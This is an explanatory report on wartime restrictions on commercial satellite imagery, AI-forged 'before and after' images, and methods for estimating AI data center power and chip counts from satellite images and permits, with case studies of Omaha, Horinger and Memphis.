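On 7 April, Bellingcat released a damage map based on free European radar images, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026). Such maps compare radar echoes from before and after an attack, because a collapsed building reflects the pulses differently from an intact one. Investigators can use them to find a damaged block, but they still needed sharp optical images to identify what stood there or what kind of weapon hit it, which radar maps seldom show.

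Chris Osieck and his colleagues combined several coarse sources to investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. They modeled the smoke using weather-satellite data and wind patterns, and compared the results with videos they had geolocated. They also needed sharper images, which their magazine bought from Airbus.

These substitutes worked best when investigators already knew where to look. Planet's daily coverage had also helped them discover unreported events and follow moving targets, such as ships smuggling stolen grain.

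### Forged images

Forged images spread early in the war. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. The post had more than 950,000 views by the time DW examined it. The first picture was a real Google Earth image from February 2025, but it showed an American naval base in Bahrain. The second was the same image with damage added by AI.

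The picture of a destroyed radar in Qatar was fake, although bases in both Qatar and Bahrain had come under attack. Fact-checkers found that the "after" picture contained buildings absent from the original, and Google's detection tool found an invisible watermark showing that Google's AI had generated at least part of the image, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026). Genuine satellite images showed damage to the Bahrain base, including to a white dome visible in the forged pair. Al Jazeera had also reported that two ballistic missiles struck Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar.

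Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist, argues that Planet's two-week delay left people without current images to check such fakes against. That is plausible, but this forgery is weak evidence for it. Dawn published a news agency's report on the fake on 9 March, the day Planet announced the delay, so the delay cannot have prompted the forgery. Investigators also needed only an old image to find its source.

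The shortage of images made real ones harder to verify. The Post's reporters could not buy American images from the same days, so they had to do extra work to verify Iran's pictures of the damage. A government accused of hiding its losses could have dismissed the Iranian pictures as fakes, and most readers could not have checked.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

Access had improved by October, though not everywhere. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from the American image reseller Apollo Mapping, said on 6 October that the areas where the company could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk significantly "in the past weeks". This was three months after Planet's reported restoration, but Apollo sells images from several operators, so Planet might have relaxed its rules while others kept theirs. At least some new Planet images of the Gulf states were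 reaching the press, including one of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher and lecturer, attacked the restrictions in a New York Times opinion video on 11 November. Ballinger and Toombs (2026) argue in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* that official pressure works because the American government is the companies' biggest customer. Ballinger described much of the year as a blackout in which he could no longer buy good images of the Middle East from American companies. Abdel-Ghani (2026), summarizing the video in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, writes that the restrictions also threatened investigations of possible war crimes, monitoring of Iran's nuclear program and assessments of refugees' needs.

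Ballinger's criticism is strongest where the restrictions covered Gaza and Lebanon, since American forces are not officially stationed in parts of the affected area. Planet had said it also wanted to protect allied forces and civilians, which could explain some of this wider coverage but is a weaker reason for keeping images from researchers months after they were taken.

Administration officials and members of Congress defended the pressure on the companies by saying Iran could use commercial images to find American forces. Vantor said it was following its own policies. The House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draft a plan for regulating satellite companies with government contracts.

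The committee had also approved a 2027 intelligence bill that would let the government block the release of "sensitive imagery that could harm national security", according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. If Congress passed it, companies would have less freedom to set their own rules. Vantor told Payload it was reviewing the bill. ICEYE, a Finnish radar-satellite company with an American business, did not oppose it but asked that operators have a say in oversight.

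Tighter American rules would not bind foreign sellers. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US government's Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide its own images of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026). Some researchers want a supplier independent of both governments. Common Space, a nonprofit co-founded by a former Maxar manager, plans a satellite to serve humanitarian groups and journalists, but it still has to raise the money and find a country outside American control to license the satellite.

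## Estimating the power and computing capacity of AI data centers from outside

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers for training and running AI models. Companies announce many of these sites but seldom say how many chips a site holds or how much of it is working. Analysts try to estimate both from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the owner has to get rid of. In this respect, data centers are easier to study than North Korea's centrifuge halls, which give off little heat.

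Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why the cooling is hard to hide. A rack is a cabinet of computers a little over 2 meters tall. A rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Blowing air through the room cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors.

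The outdoor cooling equipment is usually either a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water and has a few large fans, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over coils of refrigerant and has many small fans. Both have to release hot air or vapor, so the owner cannot simply put them under the roof.

### What to look for

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, runs a public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI reports that in November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

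Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' study of data centers describes how these features look from above and adds the gas turbines that some sites use for their main power.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Possible problems |
|---|---|---|
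| Cooling towers | Blocks with a row of large round fans | Some other cooling equipment looks similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | The fans are hard to count in most images |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin, pale boxes without fans | They may cover only part of the site's power |
| Substation | A gray slab with metal frames and transformers | It may serve a neighbor, or stand indoors |
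| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |

A large building with only truck bays around it is probably a warehouse. To estimate a data center's power, an analyst has to count its cooling fans, which requires sharp images. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across spans about 18 pixels at 0.3-meter resolution, but only half a pixel in a free Sentinel-2 image. Epoch AI therefore uses Sentinel-2 to follow land clearing and roofing, and buys sharper satellite and aerial images to examine the cooling equipment, sometimes using drones as well.

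The Federation doubts that analysts can find data centers in images from scratch, because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI usually starts with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Lewis and Eveleth had found the Yumen silos in a similar way, working from a known example at Jilantai.

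### What permits add

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

Identifying the company behind a permit may take further research. The permit for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC. Gonzalez (2023), in *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha*, reported from city documents that this company represents Google.

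Permits also show what an owner is allowed to build, which can differ from what it has built. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environment department, shows that Google's 2023 construction permit allowed 176 generators of the two main types at Omaha. By 2025 the company had installed 81. An estimate of the site's power based on the 2023 permit alone would have been more than double the correct figure.

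Permits can reveal plans before there is anything to photograph. In mid-May 2026, the land for Omaha's fourth and fifth buildings was still empty. That July, the state proposed to allow 24 more cooling towers and 76 more generators of the main types, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*. The first two buildings have seven towers each, so two more like them would need only 14. Google may be planning denser buildings, or more of them than Epoch AI expects.

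### From fans to chips

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. This gives the starting point for a chain of formulas:

1. IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
2. Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
3. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
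4. Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip
5. H100-equivalents = performance ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The cooling overhead in step 1 allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. PUE is normally averaged over time, but Epoch AI uses the ratio at full capacity, with a default of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

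In step 3, server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Step 5 divides by the number of 8-bit operations an Nvidia H100 chip can perform per second. The result is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

Analysts who know the number of chips can run step 3 in reverse to get IT power. Epoch AI trusts that result more than an estimate from cooling, but companies seldom publish their chip counts.

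### The towers at Omaha

Epoch AI tested the cooling model on one of the Omaha buildings. A close-up shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The caption says that the model gives them a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and compares this with a permit that puts the water flow at 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's conversion, 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

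144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but the flow in the permit is for two buildings. NDEE's fact sheet lists 14 towers, seven at each building. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute, so the 28 cells together handle 144,480 gallons per minute. One building's seven towers handle half of that, 72,240 gallons per minute, which is about 106 MW of cooling.

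The model's figure of 210.5 MW seems to be for both buildings, with the caption wrongly assigning it to one, though the model may instead have been wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, so 105 MW of cooling would be 1.33 times the IT power, while 210.5 MW would be 2.7 times. Epoch AI says that cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, which rules out 2.7. Even 1.33 is above the default PUE of 1.2 for Google, but if one of the seven towers is a spare, the ratio falls to 1.14.

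The generators support the same conclusion. The first building has 34 large diesel generators and 7 smaller ones, which at full load burn fuel with a heat content of about 296 MW. At 40 percent efficiency, which is typical for large diesels, they would supply about 119 MW of electricity. This is enough for 79 MW of computing equipment and its overheads, but far too little for a building that needs 210 MW of cooling. Owners do not always back up a whole site, so this would be weak evidence on its own, but together with the permit's list of towers it leaves little doubt that 210.5 MW is about twice the cooling capacity of one building.

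### How many chips in 100 MW?

Suppose an analyst has estimated a site's IT power at 100 MW. To get to a chip count, the analyst has to make several assumptions:

- All the AI chips are Nvidia B200s, at 1,200 watts each.
- The rest of each server adds 53 percent, which makes 1,836 watts per chip.
- Switches and other equipment outside the servers add another 14 percent, which makes 2,093 watts per chip.
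- The owner has filled the site, leaving no empty racks or unused power.

Epoch AI derives the overheads from Nvidia's specifications and reference design. Dividing 100 MW by 2,093 watts gives about 47,800 chips. A B200 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, 2.5 times as many as an H100, so the site has about 121,000 H100e. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need 140 MW. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the facility would cost about $3.8 billion.

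All power figures should assume full load, and all performance figures should exclude "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheets usually include it, which doubles the advertised speed. An analyst who halved the H100 figure but not the B200 figure would estimate twice the actual computing capacity for a data center using B200s.

The choice of chip matters more than any of the overheads. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives power figures and chip counts for a Meta site at Aiken and for Lake Mariner, a site that the AI company Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* covers an older Google campus in Nebraska. The table scales the estimates for these sites, and for the first Omaha building, to 100 MW.

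| Assumed contents of the 100 MW | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, as calculated above | 47,800 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia B300, as at Aiken | 45,200 | 114,000 |
| Google TPU v7, as at Lake Mariner | 59,800 | 140,000 |
| Google chips in the first Omaha building, 2024 | Not given | 51,000 |
| Google chips in the first Papillion building, by early 2023 | Not given | 27,000 |

The first building at Papillion and the first and third at Omaha each have an estimated 79 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the third Omaha building, which opened around June 2026, has the computing capacity of 111,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 40,000 for the first Omaha building and 21,000 for the Papillion building. The fivefold difference between the highest and lowest estimates comes from the chips that Epoch AI assumes are inside.

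Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner and the date. It estimates which chips each company has bought over time and assumes they go into service about three months after the sale. For a Google building that opens in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of TPUs, Google's own chips. This assumption is reasonable for a company's buildings on average, but a particular building could hold older chips moved from elsewhere or newer chips than most.

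### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means a range of roughly 71 to 140 MW. Estimates of computing capacity can have larger errors because they also depend on assumptions about which chips are installed.

The evidence for the model's accuracy is decent but limited. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It calls its results "near-perfect" in the two cases where it had the true cooling capacity. In other cases, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly to this reference data after finding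 larger errors at first. A fair test would need buildings that were not used in the tuning.

Using several independent sources improves an estimate more than refining the model of any one source. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Relying only on the highest estimate would have made the result 29 percent higher.

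The worst published error came from misidentifying the type of cooling. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A misreading that produced a plausible figure would be much harder to notice.

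Epoch AI says its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. It expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. For now the gap is serious, because the site with the most IT power in Epoch AI's database is an Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. If the buildings there are of the standard type, the estimate of 1,037 MW must depend on permits, company statements and other evidence instead of a count of fans.

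Analysts can also misjudge what a building is for. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five ordinary data centers and a tent-like building from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, after an industry expert said they were not AI buildings. Its estimate of the site's planned capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

### Finished buildings and working ones

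A building can look complete before the computers inside are running. On 22 April 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of Abilene's capacity after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was in operation. Epoch had expected the site to reach 600 MW by 1 April and moved that date to late May.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced the database, said that the method could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". It also forecast when five sites would each reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power. Abilene was due in July 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that the site had 618 MW of IT power in late October and 824 MW on 1 November. At 147 MW of facility power per building, only the second figure corresponds to more than a gigawatt of facility power, so Abilene reached the threshold three to four months late. Prometheus was due in May, but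 in late November it was still not among the five largest sites by IT power. The smallest of those had 473 MW, so Prometheus cannot have been close to a gigawatt. A good model of cooling towers does little to prevent these errors of timing and classification.

Analysts can check whether a data center is running by looking for vapor above its cooling towers. Epoch AI assumed that two buildings at Papillion were operating because vapor was rising from their towers. At another site, it saw vapor from five of the seven towers at each of two buildings and concluded that both were close to full capacity. The vapor is good evidence that the buildings were running but weaker evidence of how close they were to full capacity, because the number of towers in use does not show how much heat each one is removing, and visible vapor also depends on the weather.

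Thermal images could help. SatVu, which sells them, released one of an American data center and says it shows which chillers and transformers are active. SatVu also claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that a site's heat often reveals the start of operation days or weeks before a public announcement. The claim is plausible because transformers and chillers warm up under load, but SatVu has a commercial interest in making it. An independent comparison of thermal images with metered electricity use would be more convincing.

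Even at a working site, the figure for IT power is the maximum that the IT equipment can draw. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists checked company announcements about two sites against images. These comparisons are independent of Epoch AI's work, but the study's findings on cooling are not fully independent, because its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database.

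At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The most obvious mismatch with the satellite images was its April 2025 claim that the steelwork was finished. The images support its earlier announcement, on 15 October 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed earth.

The schedule was less reliable. In October 2024 Khazna said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The same April release that claimed the steelwork was complete gave a later date, December 2026, for the end of the first phase. An image from November 2025 showed crews still working on the roof. The Federation notes that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a reader could have doubted the first schedule without any images, but the images helped show how far behind it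 the work was.

The second site was Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The local utility had published an annotated satellite image showing a planned 150 MW substation. The Federation saw a third substation of about the same size and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement, which put the site's total at 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes 300 MW but would also fit a much smaller or larger site.

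The Memphis site became controversial because of its gas turbines. Photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 of them by April 2025, while xAI was seeking permission for only 15. The Federation calls this a clear violation. xAI said it was complying with the law, and the Shelby County Health Department, the local air-pollution regulator, said temporary turbines did not need a permit if they stayed for less than 364 days. The photographs proved how many turbines were there, which xAI's application alone would not have shown, but could not settle whether the exemption applied.

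After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12, which the Federation takes as a sign that xAI was keeping to the limit. That number was within the limit, but a count of turbines cannot show whether their emissions were legal. The case also demonstrates the value of aircraft better than that of satellites, although the Federation argues that a satellite image could have revealed the extra turbines too.

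### Projects behind schedule

SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, estimated that almost 40 percent of American data center projects due in 2026 risked finishing more than three months late, the Financial Times reported in April of that year. SynMax also estimated that more than 60 percent of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, according to a summary by Delfineo (2026). At a 1.4-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, construction was visible on only one of ten planned buildings.

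AllMind AI's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy among the companies involved in the projects. Tom's Hardware's article of the same title reports that the companies denied their projects were behind schedule.

The dispute is partly about what counts as completion. Large sites open in stages, so a company could open its first building on time while the rest of the campus was a year away. SynMax's figure is also a forecast of risk, and a developer may know about prefabricated parts or extra crews that do not show in an image. But these explanations are less convincing when a site is still bare ground close to its deadline. A project due at the end of 2027 that had not started in April 2026 had about 20 months left, near the short end of the Federation's usual range. Developers can build faster, as xAI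 did in Memphis, but it would be surprising if most of them did so at once.

### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the type of chip, the number of chips or the power consumption from images. Pilz also worked on Epoch AI's earlier database of computing clusters, according to *Acknowledgements* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. That database relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports.

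With the newer methods, analysts can largely answer the objection about power, provided they can see the cooling equipment and identify it correctly. An error of 40 percent is tolerable for many purposes, such as telling a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one or showing that a promised gigawatt site is still mostly under construction. Actual consumption remains harder to judge than capacity, though vapor and thermal images give some indication.

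Heim and Pilz are still mostly right about chips. Epoch AI can estimate computing capacity only by combining the images with assumptions about who bought which chips and when. On 6 November 2026 it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate went from 199 to 197 MW. The building was the same, but Epoch had changed its assumption about the mix of chips inside. The Federation suggests that images taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks a hall will have. That might narrow the count, but a row of racks can hold chips of any generation.

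Analysts also have trouble telling who uses the chips and for what. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms. An image of a cooling tower looks the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even at Omaha, where Google owns both the building and the chips, Epoch AI names Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as the user but marks this as "speculative".

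## Huawei's Horinger site and data centers that nobody announces

The Chinese technology company Huawei has a large AI data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Its existence is no secret. Work began after an official ceremony, and street lamps in the district carry the slogan "China's Cloud Valley", according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026). But outsiders still have to estimate how much of the site is working and which chips it contains. Epoch AI did so without being able to consult the kind of permit that American sites need.

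### Spinning fans and water vapor

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated on 6 November 2026, tracks the site through dated satellite images. Crews began clearing land in three zones around 8 October 2023. Two of the zones later had enough cooling equipment for AI, and Epoch AI left out the third because it did not.

Building 1 was structurally complete by 24 February 2025. In an image from 11 June, some of its cooling-tower fans had colored fringes. Many satellites record an image's colors a fraction of a second apart, so these fringes appear only on objects that moved in between. Epoch AI concluded that the fans were turning and the building was operating, with 42 MW of IT power.

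In March 2026, Building 1 appeared to have water vapor above some of its towers. Building 4 also had towers by then, but it had no vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By 12 May, imagery also showed colored artifacts on Building 4's fans and cars out front, which brought the estimate for the site to 87 MW. Building 5's fans were turning by 18 August, which raised the total to 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

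An image can only show that a building was running by a certain date, so Building 1 could have started at any time in the three and a half months before the June image. Fans also turn while engineers test a cooling system, perhaps before most of the chips are in place, so the fringes are good evidence that the cooling works but weaker evidence that the building is full. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Epoch AI publishes its methods but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, so other analysts would find it hard to repeat the reading exactly.

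### What the images did not supply

Several of the inputs to the Horinger estimate came from other sources.

| Input | Where it came from | What Epoch AI used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, buildings, cooling towers | Satellite images | Construction dates and cooling capacity |
| Color artifacts, vapor, parked cars | Satellite images | Which buildings are running |
| A "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 | A local government notice | An opening date in December 2026 |
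| 76% of racks occupied | A reported rate for the whole district | A reduction in every building's capacity |
| Ascend 910C and 910B chips | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a delay before use | Computing capacity |
| Room for 100,000 accelerator cards in Building 6 | A reported figure | The forecast for 2028 |

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI put the capacity of four buildings at 286 MW, including Building 2, which had not yet opened. But the Horinger page lists an expected 216 MW once that building opens. The 76 percent occupancy rate almost exactly explains the difference, since 286 × 0.76 is about 217.

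That rate is an average for a district where officials count 62 data center projects at various stages, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the rest. If they were full, the three running buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power and 107,000 H100e. Xataka reports that Epoch AI checked its result against estimates from the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). These figures lie on either side of 286 MW, so they support the reading of the cooling towers, but they don't measure how many racks are occupied.

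No image shows the chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Xataka puts the performance of a 910C at 76 percent of an H100's, so the 910Cs provide nearly all of the site's estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents.

Official statistics allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate. ABC Color reports that the district has 146,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), less than the 160,000 Epoch AI estimates for Huawei alone. Both figures can be right if officials counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics often do, while Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones. AI chips usually perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so Huawei would have around 80,000 petaflops by the officials' measure, or 55 percent of the district's total.

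Even a full server rack may not be heavily used. The Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30 percent of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color.

### Seven percent of the largest site

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. It calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center, although Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more IT power. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100 chips and its power at 946 MW. Horinger therefore has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity.

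The difference comes from the chips. By these estimates, Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100e from each megawatt and Horinger about 480. Xataka cites a similar ratio from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company that considers Nvidia's latest chips about 2.5 times as efficient. Epoch AI had to infer what Horinger contains, so the similar ratio does not confirm what is installed there. But Horinger is far smaller whatever the details, since even with every rack full it would have less than 10 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

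The largest Chinese site in the database is another campus in Inner Mongolia, not Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that campus at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW, which gives it about 11 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That percentage, rather than 7 percent, is the right one for comparing the largest American and Chinese sites.

### Working without permits

A permit helped expose the error in the cooling figure for Google's Omaha campus, but no equivalent document is public for Horinger. Epoch AI says that without regulatory documents it has less insight into a data center's future, especially before construction starts.

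Epoch AI's forecasts for Horinger rest partly on assumptions. A local government notice put the completion filing for Building 2 at around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean the structure was finished, since the August images showed little remaining work, and then allowed three months for installing servers. For Building 6, it averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings took with an estimated 550 days at another Huawei campus, and arrived at February 2028. It also had to guess which version of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip the building would get.

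The result for Building 6 looks odd because the building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. That is about 270 H100e per megawatt, little more than half the rate of the older buildings. A newer chip should not normally do worse, so at least one of the assumptions about power, chip type or occupancy is worth rechecking. There is even less evidence about the site beyond 2028. One report suggests that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed that phase.

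Permits can also help establish who owns a site. At the Ulanqab campus, which the data center company VNET is building, Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips but marks both claims as "speculative". It also has weaker evidence than at Horinger that the buildings are running, and assumed that each one opened three months after it was structurally complete.

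Some projects first come to light through a clue as small as a job advertisement. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, advertised for a senior data center engineer to work in Ulanqab, and analysts took this as a hint that it planned a site there, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Bloomberg then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek wanted to add 1 gigawatt in the city. After such a tip, an analyst can watch Ulanqab for new construction, but more than a dozen companies are planning projects there, so an image of fresh foundations would not show whether they were DeepSeek's.

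Public announcements can also mislead. On 6 August 2026 the Chinese energy company Envision announced that its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab was in operation and could support a million GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that Envision had built the first 120 MW when SemiAnalysis visited in September. That is 120 watts for each of a million GPUs, but an Nvidia B200 needs about 2,100 watts, including its share of the servers and network. The claim makes sense only for the full 2 gigawatts that Envision plans. The campus's two customers remained unnamed even after the visit.

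### How much of the world's capacity analysts have located

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled public data on about 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10 to 20 percent of global capacity as of March 2025. China accounted for 15 percent of the performance in the dataset and the United States for about 75 percent. Both figures cover only the systems found, so the Chinese figure would understate China's share of the world total if Chinese systems were harder to find.

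Pilz and colleagues say that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their AI supercomputers, but that this has not affected the coverage of the study's data. They also think the data's split between countries is broadly representative. Both claims depend on knowing roughly how much computing capacity China has, which is harder to establish when owners disclose less.

Epoch AI now covers much more. On 6 November 2026, it estimated that the sites in its database held 45 percent of all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had sold. The 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 78 percent, so 22 to 70 percent of that capacity could be somewhere else.

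*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) gives a much lower figure, reporting that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Share located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Performance of AI supercomputers | 10–20% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | July 2026, from earlier Epoch AI data | Number of chips | 15% |
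| Epoch AI | September 2026, 86 sites | Computing capacity | 44% |
| Epoch AI | 6 November 2026 | Computing capacity | 45% (30–78%) |

The 15 and 45 percent figures both come from Epoch AI's data, but from different dates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the database as it was in 2025, before much of its expansion. They also count chips, whereas Epoch AI counts computing capacity. Epoch AI mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, and their chips tend to be more powerful than average. Its share of capacity should therefore be higher than its share of chips.

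A rough calculation suggests that the date matters more. Fifteen percent of 20.2 million is about 3 million chips. The 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in the November database could power about 7.2 million chips if they were all B200s, or 36 percent of the total that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The actual share is probably lower because chipmakers have sold more since, but it is still well above 15 percent.

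The databases also use different definitions. Pilz and colleagues included only systems on one campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or operator, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, according to its *data centers*. It also uses a lower size threshold outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced.

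A site can be missing from a database without being hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and it says the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that ownership data can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company, even where nobody has found the building. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to other owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, about nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger.

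### Why small sites blend in

A small data center doesn't give off enough heat to stand out the way a large one does. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centers of three sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100.

| Capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centers worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 335–1,325 |
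| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 335–30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

A 10 MW data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. A 1 MW data center has chillers that look like a hospital's, and a 100 kW one may have nothing distinctive outside.

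The counts in the last column come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who did not give a count for data centers above 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten put that count between 1,325 and 30,000, but the lower limit should be 335. Pilz and Heim's estimate allows for as few as 335 data centers above 10 MW, so there could be fewer than 1,325 above 1 MW.

The same amount of power also supports more computing capacity as chips improve. A 10 MW site would have about 12,000 H100e with B200s, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power. If satellites can only find sites above a fixed number of megawatts, the amount of computing capacity that can go unnoticed therefore grows.

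### The 10 MW claim

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and might fail below that. The claim rests on one piece of open research, a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed every smaller one.

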